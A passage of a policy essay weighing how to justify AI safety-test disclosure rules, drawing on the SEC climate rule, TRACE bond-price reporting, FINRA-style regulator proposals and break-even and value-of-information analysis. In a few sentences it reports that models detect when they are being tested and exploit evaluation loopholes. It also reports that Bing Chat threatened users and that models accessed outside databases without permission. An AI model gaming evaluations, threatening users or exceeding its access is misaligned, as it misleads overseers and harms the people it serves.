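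Both sides pointed to the same voluntary reports. The SEC's majority noted that many companies already discussed climate change, but in ways that investors found inconsistent and hard to compare. Hester Peirce, who voted against the climate disclosure rule, replied that existing law already required companies to disclose all material risks, including climate risks, and that the SEC hadn't shown why climate risks needed special treatment. The majority could show that disclosure was uneven, but it had more trouble showing that investors lost money as a result. Many critics suspected that the rule's real aim was to reduce emissions, an externality outside the SEC's usual work.

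The rule never took effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 while opponents challenged it in court, and in March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending it. That September the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court hearing the case, paused the proceedings until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it. The judges hadn't decided whether the SEC's economic analysis was good enough.

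An SEC rule on AI safety tests could run into the same argument. Developers' system cards are uneven, like the climate reports, so a majority could call them inadequate while dissenters called them proof that the market was working. Critics could also say the SEC was using investors as a pretext for protecting the public. A legislature can declare that purpose openly, as California's did in SB 53 when it justified incident reports by the need to inform authorities promptly of risks to public safety.

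## Bond price reporting, a mandate whose effects could be measured

Economists know much more about a narrower disclosure rule that took effect in July 2002. It requires dealers in American corporate bonds to report their trades to the Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE), which publishes the prices. Investors can therefore see what others have just paid for a company's bonds, whereas the disclosures required by the 1933 and 1934 Acts are the company's own description of itself.

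### A market that ran by telephone

In the 1930s corporate bonds mostly traded on exchanges, where anyone could see the prices. After the Second World War, trading moved to dealers, who negotiated privately with each customer. An investor who wanted to know what a bond was worth could ask dealers for quotes or buy an estimate from a pricing service (Asquith, Covert and Pathak, 2013, *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*).

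Suppose a retired teacher wanted to sell bonds with a face value of $20,000. An hour earlier, a dealer had sold the same bond to an insurance company for 99 cents on the dollar. The dealer offered the teacher 96 cents. The teacher could not find out about the earlier sale and accepted $19,200 for bonds that would have brought $19,800 at the insurer's price.

Representative John Dingell believed that something like this had happened to him. At a September 1998 congressional hearing, he said he had sold "some very good bonds" for 60 cents on the dollar and could not learn why the price was so low (Dingell, 1998, *Bond Market and Mutual Fund Fee Transparency*). He promised the industry "maximum pain" and legislation if it didn't start publishing prices.

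### What officials could show before the rule

According to the magazine CFO, the SEC had held the power to require electronic price reporting since 1975 but had dropped the matter several times. Arthur Levitt, its chairman, took it up again in 1998 after a staff review found that investors had much less price information for corporate bonds than for government bonds. In his speech *The Importance of Transparency In America's Debt Market*, Levitt (1998) argued that investors "have a right to know" these prices and complained that a fruit buyer had better information. He also said in the speech that the bond market as a whole was "functioning effectively", which suggests he did not think the market had failed.

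Levitt asked the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to collect and publish the prices. He predicted that publication would attract more investors and so increase trading, which would benefit even the dealers. The NASD became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in 2007.

The dealers predicted the opposite. A dealer who buys a large block of bonds has to hold it until buyers turn up, and the gap between the buying and selling price compensates the dealer for the risk of holding it. They argued that if everyone could see what the dealer had paid, buyers would bargain the gap down, and dealers would stop holding bonds that were hard to sell. The Bond Market Association, which represented them, was most worried about risky, rarely traded bonds. Opponents also argued that if price data were valuable, some company would already be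 selling it. The industry created its own internet system that showed prices only for safer bonds, but InvestmentNews' *SEC PUSHING HARD ON BOND PRICES* reported that Levitt thought it fell short.

In his testimony to Congress, *Transparency in the United States Debt Market and Mutual Fund Fees*, Levitt (1998) answered the dealers by saying that the same fears had been raised about government and municipal bonds and had proved groundless. He did not estimate how much hidden prices cost investors. The SEC could hardly have produced a complete estimate, because no regulator had routine access to the records of all corporate bond trades, as the SEC told Congress the next year.

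The SEC therefore had a plausible mechanism, direct evidence that the information was missing, and a congressman's anecdote about being cheated. This meets the lowest of the three standards and part of the middle one. It would probably have fallen short of the standard Circular A-4 later set for federal agencies, but Chilson and Rinehart might have accepted it.

### Publication in stages

From July 1, 2002, dealers had to report trades in all eligible bonds, but the NASD published the prices of only some of them. It added the rest in stages because of the dealers' warnings.

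| Stage | Start | Bonds whose prices the NASD began to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2002 | Safer ("investment-grade") issues of at least $1 billion, and 50 high-yield bonds |
| 2 | March 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million with a rating of A- or better; 120 BBB bonds followed in April |
| 3A | October 2004 | 9,558 more bonds |
| 3B | February 2005 | 3,016 more bonds, mostly high-yield, with a delay for some large trades |

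For more than two years, the NASD held records of trades whose prices the public couldn't see. Researchers later used these records to compare bonds whose prices had just become public with bonds whose prices were still private. Suppose the cost of trading the first group falls from 60 to 40 cents per $100, while the cost of trading the second falls from 60 to 50. Something that affected the whole market, such as calmer interest rates, probably explains ten cents of the first group's fall, and researchers attribute the other ten to publication.

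This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the rule. The NASD assigned bonds to stages by size and credit rating, so the groups already differed before the rule. The method also gives a wrong estimate if publishing some prices affects bonds whose prices remain private.

### What happened to trading costs

Because no TRACE records exist from before July 2002, *Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) uses insurance companies' trades to study the first stage. Trading costs fell by about 50%, or 5 to 8 cents per $100 traded, for the bonds that TRACE covered and by about 20% for those it didn't.

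Bessembinder and colleagues interpret the 20% as a spillover, since a published price for one bond helps an investor judge what a similar bond is worth. If they are right, the 20% is part of the benefit of publication, but it should be subtracted if trading was getting cheaper anyway. They also found that the largest dealers lost market share, which suggests that competition increased.

Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007), in *Corporate Bond Market Transaction Costs and Transparency*, used TRACE records from January 2003 to January 2005. Trading costs were lower for bonds with published prices, and they fell when publication began. In a 2005 draft, Edwards and colleagues estimated the saving at about 5 cents per $100. Investors were trading roughly $2 trillion a year in bonds whose prices were still private, so full publication would save them at least $1 billion a year. Two of the three researchers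 worked for the SEC and the third had been its chief economist, so they had an interest in the result.

The NASD also commissioned an experiment. In April 2003 it began publishing prices for 120 bonds rated BBB, the lowest investment grade. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) paired each of the 90 that traded actively with a similar bond in the same industry whose prices stayed private. They found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for the bonds whose prices were published, except on very large trades. They found no effect on bonds that traded very rarely, and no increase in trading. They judged the overall effect on liquidity (how easily investors can trade without moving the price) to be neutral or positive.

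None of these studies covered stages 3A and 3B, which included most of the risky bonds that the dealers had warned about. Asquith and colleagues studied those stages after FINRA released the unpublished records in 2010. They reported in a 2013 paper that prices for the same bond on the same day became less scattered in every stage they could measure. In stage 3B, the standard deviation of prices within a day fell by 24.7%, but trading volume relative to the size of the issue also fell, by 41.3%.

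Asquith and colleagues revised the paper in 2019 using better records, which identified individual dealers by code. They estimate that the cost of buying and reselling a stage 3B bond fell by 22.9% per trade and that the number of trades fell by 71.1%, but they no longer found a significant change in volume. The trades that disappeared were mostly smaller than $100,000, the small investors' trades that supporters of TRACE had expected to increase.

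Both sides' forecasts were therefore partly wrong. The extra trading Levitt predicted didn't appear, and the decline the dealers predicted appeared mainly in the riskiest bonds, where trading also became cheaper. The 2013 and 2019 versions of the paper also differ on volume, even though they use the same natural experiment and overlapping records of millions of trades.

### Savings for customers, losses for dealers

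Asquith and colleagues estimate the total saving at $605 million a year, or about 1.4 cents per $100 traded in a market with $4.4 trillion of trades a year. They also estimate that dealers lost about $695 million a year in revenue, so most of the saving was probably a transfer from dealers to customers. The saving doesn't measure the market failure, which includes only what society as a whole lost because prices were hidden, such as the value of worthwhile trades that never took place.

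Dealers lost less than the revenue figure suggests. Schwert (2021), in *The Effects of Transparency on OTC Market making*, finds that their average profits fell by about 24% but the risk of dealing fell by a similar proportion. Customers' costs fell, but Bessembinder and Maxwell (2008), in *Transparency and the Corporate Bond Market*, conclude that dealers also cut the quantity and quality of their services. Almost all the dealers they surveyed thought that trading had become harder.

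The SEC and the NASD acted on a plausible mechanism and thin evidence, then collected the records that let others check whether they had been right. This supports the argument that a disclosure rule can come before proof of its benefits, provided that officials design the rule so that its benefits can be measured. But this is only one case, and the regulators chose a market where dealers already recorded, for every trade, the number the regulators wanted to change.

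### Municipal bonds

Disclosure developed in the reverse order for municipal bonds, which American states, cities and public agencies issue. Congress exempted these issuers from the registration and reporting duties of the 1933 and 1934 Acts. In 1975, the year New York City nearly went bankrupt, Congress created the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board to write rules for dealers, but barred the board and the SEC from making issuers file documents before a sale.

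In 1983 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two nuclear plants it never finished. The SEC couldn't demand documents from issuers, so in 1989 it adopted Rule 15c2-12, which requires dealers to obtain and review the issuer's disclosure document before bringing a new bond to market. Since amendments in 1994, dealers have also had to make sure the issuer has promised to publish yearly financial information and notices of events such as missed payments.

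Unlike TRACE, this rule responded to a documented loss. But it applied to nearly all sizeable new issues at once, so researchers had no comparable group of bonds to be covered at a later stage. The strength of the evidence before a rule therefore doesn't determine how well its effects can be measured afterwards.

Enforcing the rule through dealers also had limits. In 2014 the SEC offered lenient terms to firms that reported their own violations, and 72 underwriters, which handled about 96% of the market, eventually settled. They had sold bonds using documents that misstated whether issuers had kept earlier promises to disclose. A government that lacked power over AI developers could similarly put duties on cloud companies or large customers, but it would rely on them to check information that the developer controls.

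The evidence on municipal bond price reporting resembles the evidence on TRACE. Since January 2005, dealers have had to report municipal bond trades within 15 minutes. Asquith and colleagues cite Schultz, who found that prices for newly issued bonds became much less scattered after the change. They also cite Brancaccio, Li and Schürhoff, who found that trading fell in uninsured municipal bonds but not in insured ones.

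### The dispute over how fast to publish

Studies of TRACE didn't settle how quickly dealers should report trades. The reporting deadline fell from 75 minutes in 2002 to 15 minutes in July 2005. In 2018 an SEC advisory group proposed a 48-hour delay in publishing the largest trades, to encourage dealers to make them. FINRA put the plan on hold after several investment firms, including Vanguard, opposed it, according to the Risk.net editorial *Corporate bond markets need more transparency*. Large fund managers should have been among the plan's strongest supporters if the delay would clearly have helped customers.

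Gary Gensler, who became SEC chair in 2021, wanted instead to shorten the delay, as WatersTechnology's *Gensler calls for enhanced US bond market transparency* reported. In September 2024 the SEC approved a one-minute limit, with more time for manual trades and for firms that trade little. Smaller dealers objected that the cost of new systems would fall hardest on them, and kept lobbying against the change after the vote.

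The European Union introduced its own version of TRACE in January 2018, but with exceptions that covered almost the whole market. The 15-minute limit applied only to bonds that the EU's securities regulator classed as liquid, and just 0.21% of bonds qualified that year. Some countries let dealers wait up to four weeks. In 2024 the EU replaced these national delays with a common scale, from 15 minutes for medium-sized trades in liquid bonds to four weeks for the largest trades, and provided for a single published feed of bond trades. The United Kingdom, which had inherited the EU's rules, introduced a simpler system in December 2025.

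Some evidence from Europe contradicts the American results. In *Rethinking Transparency*, Meli, Todorova and Diaz (2024) studied two changes to which European bonds had to have their prices published. They found that publication raised trading costs and made dealers less willing to buy bonds with their own money. Dealers more often looked for another customer to take the other side, so sellers had to wait. Meli and colleagues work for Barclays, a major dealer with a stake in the answer. Their explanation is still plausible: publication does more harm when holding bonds is expensive, as it became for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The American evidence predates that crisis, and a rule that worked in 2003 might work less well under different conditions.

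### Why safety tests are harder to study

A system like TRACE for AI would first need shared test methods. A bond price means the same thing whichever dealer reports it, and a dealer can't improve it by choosing an easier way to measure it, but a biology filter's failure rate depends on how hard the testers tried to get past it.

Bond prices are also far more numerous than frontier model releases. After cleaning the records, Asquith and colleagues still had more than 22 million trades from four and a half years. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each releases a few major ones a year.

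TRACE differs most from the state AI laws in its intended outcome. Its supporters wanted cheaper and fairer trades, and each trade provides evidence of whether they got them. The state AI laws aim to prevent catastrophes that may never happen even without a law. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious incident every year, and publishing test results halves that chance. If five of them publish for ten years and five don't, researchers should expect half an incident in the first group and one in the second. The second group also has a 36% chance of having no incidents. After a decade, even a rule that halved the risk would probably look useless or unproven.

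Legislators can still copy the staged introduction. SB 53's main duties applied to all large developers from the same day in January 2026, so researchers can compare those developers only with smaller companies, which differ in much more than their duty to publish. A future law could instead require every large developer to report its biology, cyber and loss-of-control tests to the state confidentially from the start. The state would then publish one kind of result each year, in a randomly chosen order.

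Researchers couldn't count catastrophes in such a scheme, but they could measure more frequent events. State testers could run the same set of attacks on every model each quarter and record how many succeed. If developers closed holes faster in the area that had just become public than in the areas still waiting, publication would be the likely reason. With so few developers, researchers could detect only a large effect. If publishing results about one filter led a company to improve all its filters, the comparison would miss part of the effect, just as it might with Bessembinder and colleagues' spillovers. For a year or two, the state would also have to withhold some results that it believed people could use, as the NASD did with bond prices.

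### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 several officials and executives proposed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, which runs TRACE. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, where independent technical experts would review AI models. A few days later, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator that would report to the SEC. The accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September did not create such a regulator.

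The proposals came after a summer in which the government improvised its AI policy. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these measures excessive. A permanent body would at least give developers rules they could read in advance.

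*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a private body to regulate frontier AI developers. Every developer with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join. Congress rarely lets agencies pay the $1 million a year that good AI engineers can earn, but a private body funded by a levy on computing providers could pay that much. Its technical staff could also write rules faster than a federal agency. To prevent capture by the industry, Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board, as at FINRA, where 12 public governors sit with 10 from the industry. If the body failed to write a rule its government supervisor requested, the supervisor could write it instead.

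The research on TRACE doesn't support these proposals. It measured the effects of making bond prices public, which would presumably have been much the same if the SEC had run the system itself. The proposals are mainly about testing models before release, and Thomas's design includes no duty to publish the results. The NASD collected bond trade data and then published it, and the publication lowered trading costs. A body like the one Thomas proposes could collect comparable test results in confidence and never publish them.

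The NASD's members were dealers, and many dealers opposed publishing their prices. It created TRACE only after the SEC had asked it to and a senior congressman had threatened legislation. An association of AI developers would have similar reasons to avoid publishing unflattering test results, so Thomas's provision for a supervisor who can step in seems essential.

The Cato Institute accepts that governments need outside technical expertise to evaluate frontier models, but objects to giving so much power to one private body. If developers need that body's approval to release a model, it can decide which companies stay in business. The Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to private parties, so a federal agency would have to supervise the body closely, which would bring back the delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. A similar shift happened in finance, where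 the 1934 Act left the exchanges largely to govern themselves until 1975, when Congress gave the SEC much more control over their rules and discipline.

Cato would instead charter several specialised private evaluators, each under an agency that knows the field. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. Competition between evaluators could improve the tests, but it could also produce results that can't be compared or let developers choose the most lenient evaluator. Cato would partly address these problems by having the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set a minimum standard for all evaluators.

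Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, thinks careful design could not save a FINRA-like regulator for AI. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because the people who enforce federal law for it were not appointed as the Constitution requires. The Foundation has made that argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If it succeeded, Congress would have to give the job of regulating AI to a different kind of body, and FINRA's existing work would also be in doubt.

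Cato's objection leaves more room for disclosure. Cato would let private bodies develop and run tests, but a federal agency would have to make any decision to compel disclosure, or promptly review it before it took effect. TRACE broadly fits this arrangement, since the NASD built and ran the system but the SEC approved its reporting rules before they took effect.

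## How to justify a disclosure rule when the failure cannot be measured

Researchers could measure TRACE's effects because dealers had reported millions of trades. Legislators considering an AI disclosure rule have no such record, and may still lack one years after the rule takes effect. But they can reason about whether the rule is worth having, using methods officials already apply to other risks they can't measure. The costs, losses and probabilities in the worked examples below are invented unless the text names a source.

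### Why the number is missing

Officials may be unable to measure a market failure because companies keep the data private, because the harm is rare, or because it hasn't happened yet. A disclosure rule solves only the first of these problems. For example, a developer knows how often its biology filter failed in testing and whether customers asked about it. If every developer published this information, officials could see how much filters differ and whether buyers had been paying the same for good and bad ones.

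Disclosure does much less when the harm is rare. Suppose frontier developers go ten years without causing a catastrophe. We would expect that if the annual chance were one in a million, but it would also happen about one time in eighteen if the annual chance were 25%. Publishing every test result wouldn't lengthen that record of safe years. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were one reason engineers neglected safety warnings.

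Some of the harms that worry legislators would come from models that nobody has built, so officials can only predict them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that good policy can rest on prediction, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. The report counts simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence. The nuclear comparison makes AI forecasts seem more reliable than they are, because physicists have a well-tested theory of fission, but nobody has a comparable theory linking a model's virology score to the chance of an attack.

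Published test results can improve such predictions, but the tests are becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. A developer could then publish a misleading result without knowing it. Legislators therefore promise too much if they say a disclosure rule will reveal the size of the market failure. The rule can reveal what developers know, but estimating the expected loss from a catastrophe will still require judgement.

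### Is the demand for proof circular?

Casper and colleagues argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. By the same reasoning, it would be circular to make regulators prove a market failure before they can require disclosure, because the proof depends on information that only developers have.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but say it is a reason to adopt a process rule.

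They also doubt that companies will volunteer the information officials need. In February 2023, Microsoft released the chatbot Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. A company that follows this advice has no written record of the dangers to disclose, either voluntarily or when officials demand it.

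A critic can reply that officials have other ways to get evidence. They can study what companies publish voluntarily, as Wan and colleagues did for the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but this shows which information is missing, not what it contains. They can also subpoena documents, as the Senate did with National City Bank, but investigators then choose which documents to make public, so nobody learns how typical those documents are.

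Random sampling would solve that problem. Suppose a state drew 100 safety tests at random from developers' records, compared each with its published account, and found that 30 of the accounts left out a bad result. The true rate of omission would probably be between 21% and 40%. That would be evidence that the failure occurs, which is what the middle of the three standards requires. The state could get this evidence without imposing a permanent duty on anyone. The method fails only if developers haven't kept proper records.

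Outside researchers can sometimes show that a product is harmful without seeing the company's files, as they did with tobacco. Bommasani and colleagues recount that a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a death rate 52% higher among smokers, and that the US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer ten years later. Cigarette companies kept their own research secret throughout. The outside researchers succeeded because smoking killed enough people for them to measure the effect. Researchers could study AI-assisted fraud in the same way, but not biological attacks that have never happened.

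The circularity objection therefore defeats the claim that officials need proof before they may compel anything. Defenders of SB 53 still need separate arguments for making the duty permanent, applying it to every large developer and publishing the results, because officials could instead compel evidence through subpoenas or sampling, which impose much less. One such argument is that customers and outside experts also need information to make decisions.

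### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Bommasani and colleagues also tell policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they see the lack of knowledge about it as a reason to adopt policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

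Governor Newsom's decisions fit this reasoning. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and said regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. He asked for the California report the same month, and a year later he signed SB 53, which requires disclosure but does not forbid releases. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls the law a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

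In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) gave the fullest defence of this approach in *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They explain that under SB 53, companies design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. They add that risks once considered hypothetical are now documented, because models have exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and entered outside databases without permission. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports, so this isn't an independent verdict on the California approach. One contributor to the second report has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the state office that receives developers' filings.

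A disclosure rule produces evidence, but officials still have to decide how much is enough, and most of it comes from the companies they regulate. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that organisations submit to federal agencies, describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of what they send. A small state office that receives hundreds of pages on test methods may depend on the developer to explain them.

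### Break-even analysis

A regulator can do a break-even calculation knowing only the rule's cost and the size of the loss it is meant to prevent. Suppose a disclosure rule costs $50 million a year and the loss would be a $100 billion disaster. Dividing the cost by the loss gives 0.0005, so the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 0.20% to 0.15%.

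The main problem with this method is that the required cut in risk sounds easy to achieve. If the feared disaster would cost $10 trillion, the necessary cut in its probability falls to 0.0005 percentage points, or one chance in 200,000. Almost any rule could pass, including a useless one, because nobody can disprove such a small reduction.

It is more useful to ask what share of the risk the rule would have to remove to be justified. For the $100 billion disaster, that share depends heavily on how likely the disaster would be without the rule.

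| Yearly probability without the rule | Share of the risk the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.04% | 125%, which is impossible |

Someone who thinks the probability is 1% can reasonably believe that publishing test results would reduce it by a twentieth. Someone who thinks it is 0.1% would have to believe that publication would halve it, which is much harder to defend. The calculation shows what each side has to believe about the effect of publication, but it doesn't show who is right about the probability.

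*The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) suggests further ways to make the method more rigorous. Sunstein, who ran OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, from 2009 to 2012, uses the example of a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million but could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. Sunstein calculates that the gap was at least $200 million on most reasonable assumptions. To justify the rule, the department relied on benefits it couldn't price, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. Officials then valued each life saved at $9 million, so to close a $200 million gap, those benefits had to be worth as much as saving about 22 more people.

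Sunstein wants officials to set a lower or upper bound on a rule's benefits where they can. New York's definition of catastrophic risk supplies such a bound, because it starts at just over fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. If each death is valued at $9 million, fifty deaths amount to $450 million. A rule that cost $50 million a year and prevented only incidents of that size would have to cut their yearly probability by 11 percentage points to break even, or by 5 points if the incidents each caused $1 billion in damage. A disclosure rule is unlikely to do either unless such incidents are common. Supporters who justify the rule by catastrophes alone must therefore have in mind catastrophes much larger than the law's minimum.

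If officials can't set a bound, Sunstein suggests comparing the benefit with one that already has an accepted value. If that fails too, he would have them say what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs. He calls this "conditional justification". For SB 53, a condition might be that developers fix a certain number of serious flaws each year because outsiders read about their tests.

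In *Breaking Bad?* (2014), Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk will be any better at setting bounds on it. He lists disasters that agencies failed to take seriously, such as the tsunami that led to nuclear meltdowns and the blowout of a deep-water oil rig. He also warns against asking only whether a rule's benefits will probably exceed its costs. Suppose a rule costing $50 million has a 90% chance of bringing $10 million in benefits and a 10% chance of bringing $1 billion. Its costs will probably exceed its benefits, but its expected benefit is $109 million. Farber concludes that the case for break-even analysis is unproven, and he fears that its simplicity will lead people to mistake guesses for findings.

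### The value of information

Break-even analysis treats disclosure as a way to prevent harm directly, but officials can also value disclosure as a way to make a better decision later.

Suppose legislators are considering a binding rule, such as a compulsory safeguard. If the market is failing, the rule produces a net gain of 100; if not, it produces a net loss of 60. They estimate a 30% chance that the market is failing. The rule's expected net gain is 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so they don't adopt it, and the result is zero.

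Suppose a disclosure rule would give them a signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the market is failing. The signal can be right or wrong in either case, so there are four possible combinations.

| | Market is failing | Market is working |
|---|---|---|
| Signal points to a failure | 24% | 14% |
| Signal points to no failure | 6% | 56% |

If the signal points to a failure, the chance of a failure rises from 30% to 63%, and the legislators adopt the safeguard. Otherwise they don't adopt it. The expected result is 0.24 × 100 − 0.14 × 60 = 15.6. Without the signal it would be zero, so the information is worth 15.6. A disclosure rule that costs less than this is worthwhile, even though the evidence doesn't yet justify the safeguard.

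The answer depends on how accurate the signal is. If it is right 60% of the time, it is worth only 1.2, and below about 58% it is worth nothing. No one knows how accurate a signal the published summaries provide. Its errors may also skew towards missed dangers, which are more likely than false alarms when a test is rushed or a model detects that it is being tested.

The answer also depends on what legislators believed beforehand. If they put the chance of a failure at 5%, a signal pointing to a failure raises it to only 17%. They still wouldn't adopt the safeguard, so the information has no value to them. A critic who is nearly certain that the market works can therefore reject the disclosure rule without contradicting themselves. The information also has no value for this purpose if the safeguard couldn't pass the legislature whatever the results showed.

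Developers sometimes gather this kind of information voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group under the name Project Glasswing, partly to learn about its risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues present this as a real example of the limited trial they model. To the extent that developers run such trials anyway, they don't need a mandate to inform their own decisions. A mandate adds value only by informing other people's decisions, or by prompting trials that developers would have skipped because the harm would fall on outsiders.

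### Wrongly acting and wrongly waiting

The same figures show how much proof officials should ask for. Officials can err by imposing a rule on a market that works or by leaving a failing market alone. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of a failure is greater than the cost of wrongly acting divided by the combined cost of both mistakes. For the safeguard, that threshold is 60 ÷ (60 + 100), or 37.5%.

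If a disclosure rule loses 5 when the market works and gains 20 when it doesn't, its threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20%. Legislators who put the chance of a market failure at 30% should then adopt the disclosure rule and reject the safeguard. Courts similarly demand more proof to imprison someone than to award damages. On this view, a single standard of proof for every kind of regulation is a mistake, because it ignores how much harm each rule does if it is unnecessary.

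Some critics would refuse to name a probability. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, who say there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence. Officials who agree can choose the option whose worst mistake is smallest, a method called minimax regret. This method can favour regulation. The worst mistake from adopting the safeguard is a loss of 60 and the worst from rejecting it is a loss of 100, so officials using minimax regret would adopt the safeguard, though they would reject it if they used the calculation with probabilities.

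Both methods require someone to estimate how much harm each mistake would do, and advocates tend to pick examples that suit them. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the harm from waiting with the histories of tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet. In the internet case, researchers had warned about weak computer security for years before 1988, when a student's program got out of his control and spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Casper and colleagues add acid rain and the ozone layer, where industries also delayed regulation by calling for more research. The danger proved real in all five cases, so they show how much harm waiting can do but not how often early warnings prove false. Officials need to know both to compare the mistakes fairly.

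The comparison also has to give extra weight to mistakes that nobody can undo, which is where the option value of waiting comes in.

### Prices from insurers and investors

Officials who distrust their own estimates could look for a market in which people bet money on the risk, such as insurance. Bommasani and colleagues suggest encouraging insurance to make companies bear more of the harm they cause. Premiums would also give officials an estimate of the risk. If an insurer charged $20 million a year to cover $1 billion of damage, its own estimate of the annual chance of a full payout would be at most about 2%.

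A catastrophe bond gives a similar number. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. Suppose investors put $100 million into a fund that pays victims if a developer's model causes more than $1 billion in damage within a year. Otherwise, the investors get their money back with interest. If they demand 3 percentage points more interest than on a safe bond, they think the chance of losing everything is no more than about 3%. If the extra interest fell to 2 points after the developer published convincing tests, the developer would save $1 million a year, and officials would have a market estimate of what the tests revealed.

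For the worst AI risks, this market may not exist when officials need it. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Insurers can hardly price the risk of a filter failing when they don't know its failure rate, so officials may need disclosure before they can get a useful price. Any price that does exist may overstate the risk, because insurers and investors want to be paid for taking a gamble, or understate it, because the price leaves out harm that no victim can trace to a developer or that exceeds the policy limit.

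### The dispute over putting numbers on rules

Economists and lawyers have argued over similar problems in finance. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, required more than 200 new rules, and opponents often succeeded in challenging regulators' economic analysis in court.

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, Harvard law professor John Coates (2015) tested cost-benefit analysis on six important rules, including higher capital requirements for banks and the disclosure rules under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which make listed companies report on their internal financial controls. He found that precise and reliable quantified analysis "remains unfeasible" for such rules, and he argued against letting judges require it.

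Eric Posner and Glen Weyl replied in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015) that Coates had confused whether regulators should weigh costs against benefits with how uncertain the present figures are. They thought he had exaggerated the difficulty, and that uncertainty was a reason to pay for more research. In *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits* (2014), Revesz likewise points out that government funding has helped researchers quantify important kinds of benefit. He welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts effort from quantifying benefits.

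The economist John Cochrane (2014) explains in *Challenges for Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* why financial rules are harder to assess than environmental ones. Environmental rules focus on simple actions, such as releasing a pollutant, while the effects of financial rules depend on how people, markets and politicians react. A duty to publish safety tests is like a financial rule in that its benefits depend on how readers respond.

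Both positions give some support to an AI disclosure rule. If Coates is right, the lack of a reliable number is no reason to reject the rule. Posner and Weyl's argument implies that someone should pay for research to produce the number, and researchers would need the test records that a disclosure rule could supply. The two sides would still disagree about what courts should do until that research is done. In the conflict-minerals case, the D.C. Circuit let a rule stand even though the SEC couldn't quantify its benefits.

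### Conditions for acting without a measurement

A legislature that adopts a disclosure rule without measuring the failure can still make itself accountable for acting on a guess. It should first write down how it expects the rule to work. A break-even calculation shows how far the probability of harm must fall to justify the rule, but not how publishing a summary would reduce it. The statement should name the readers and what they will do, for example: "Outside researchers will find weaknesses in the published test methods, and developers will correct them." Officials can check a claim that specific, unlike a claim that transparency builds trust.

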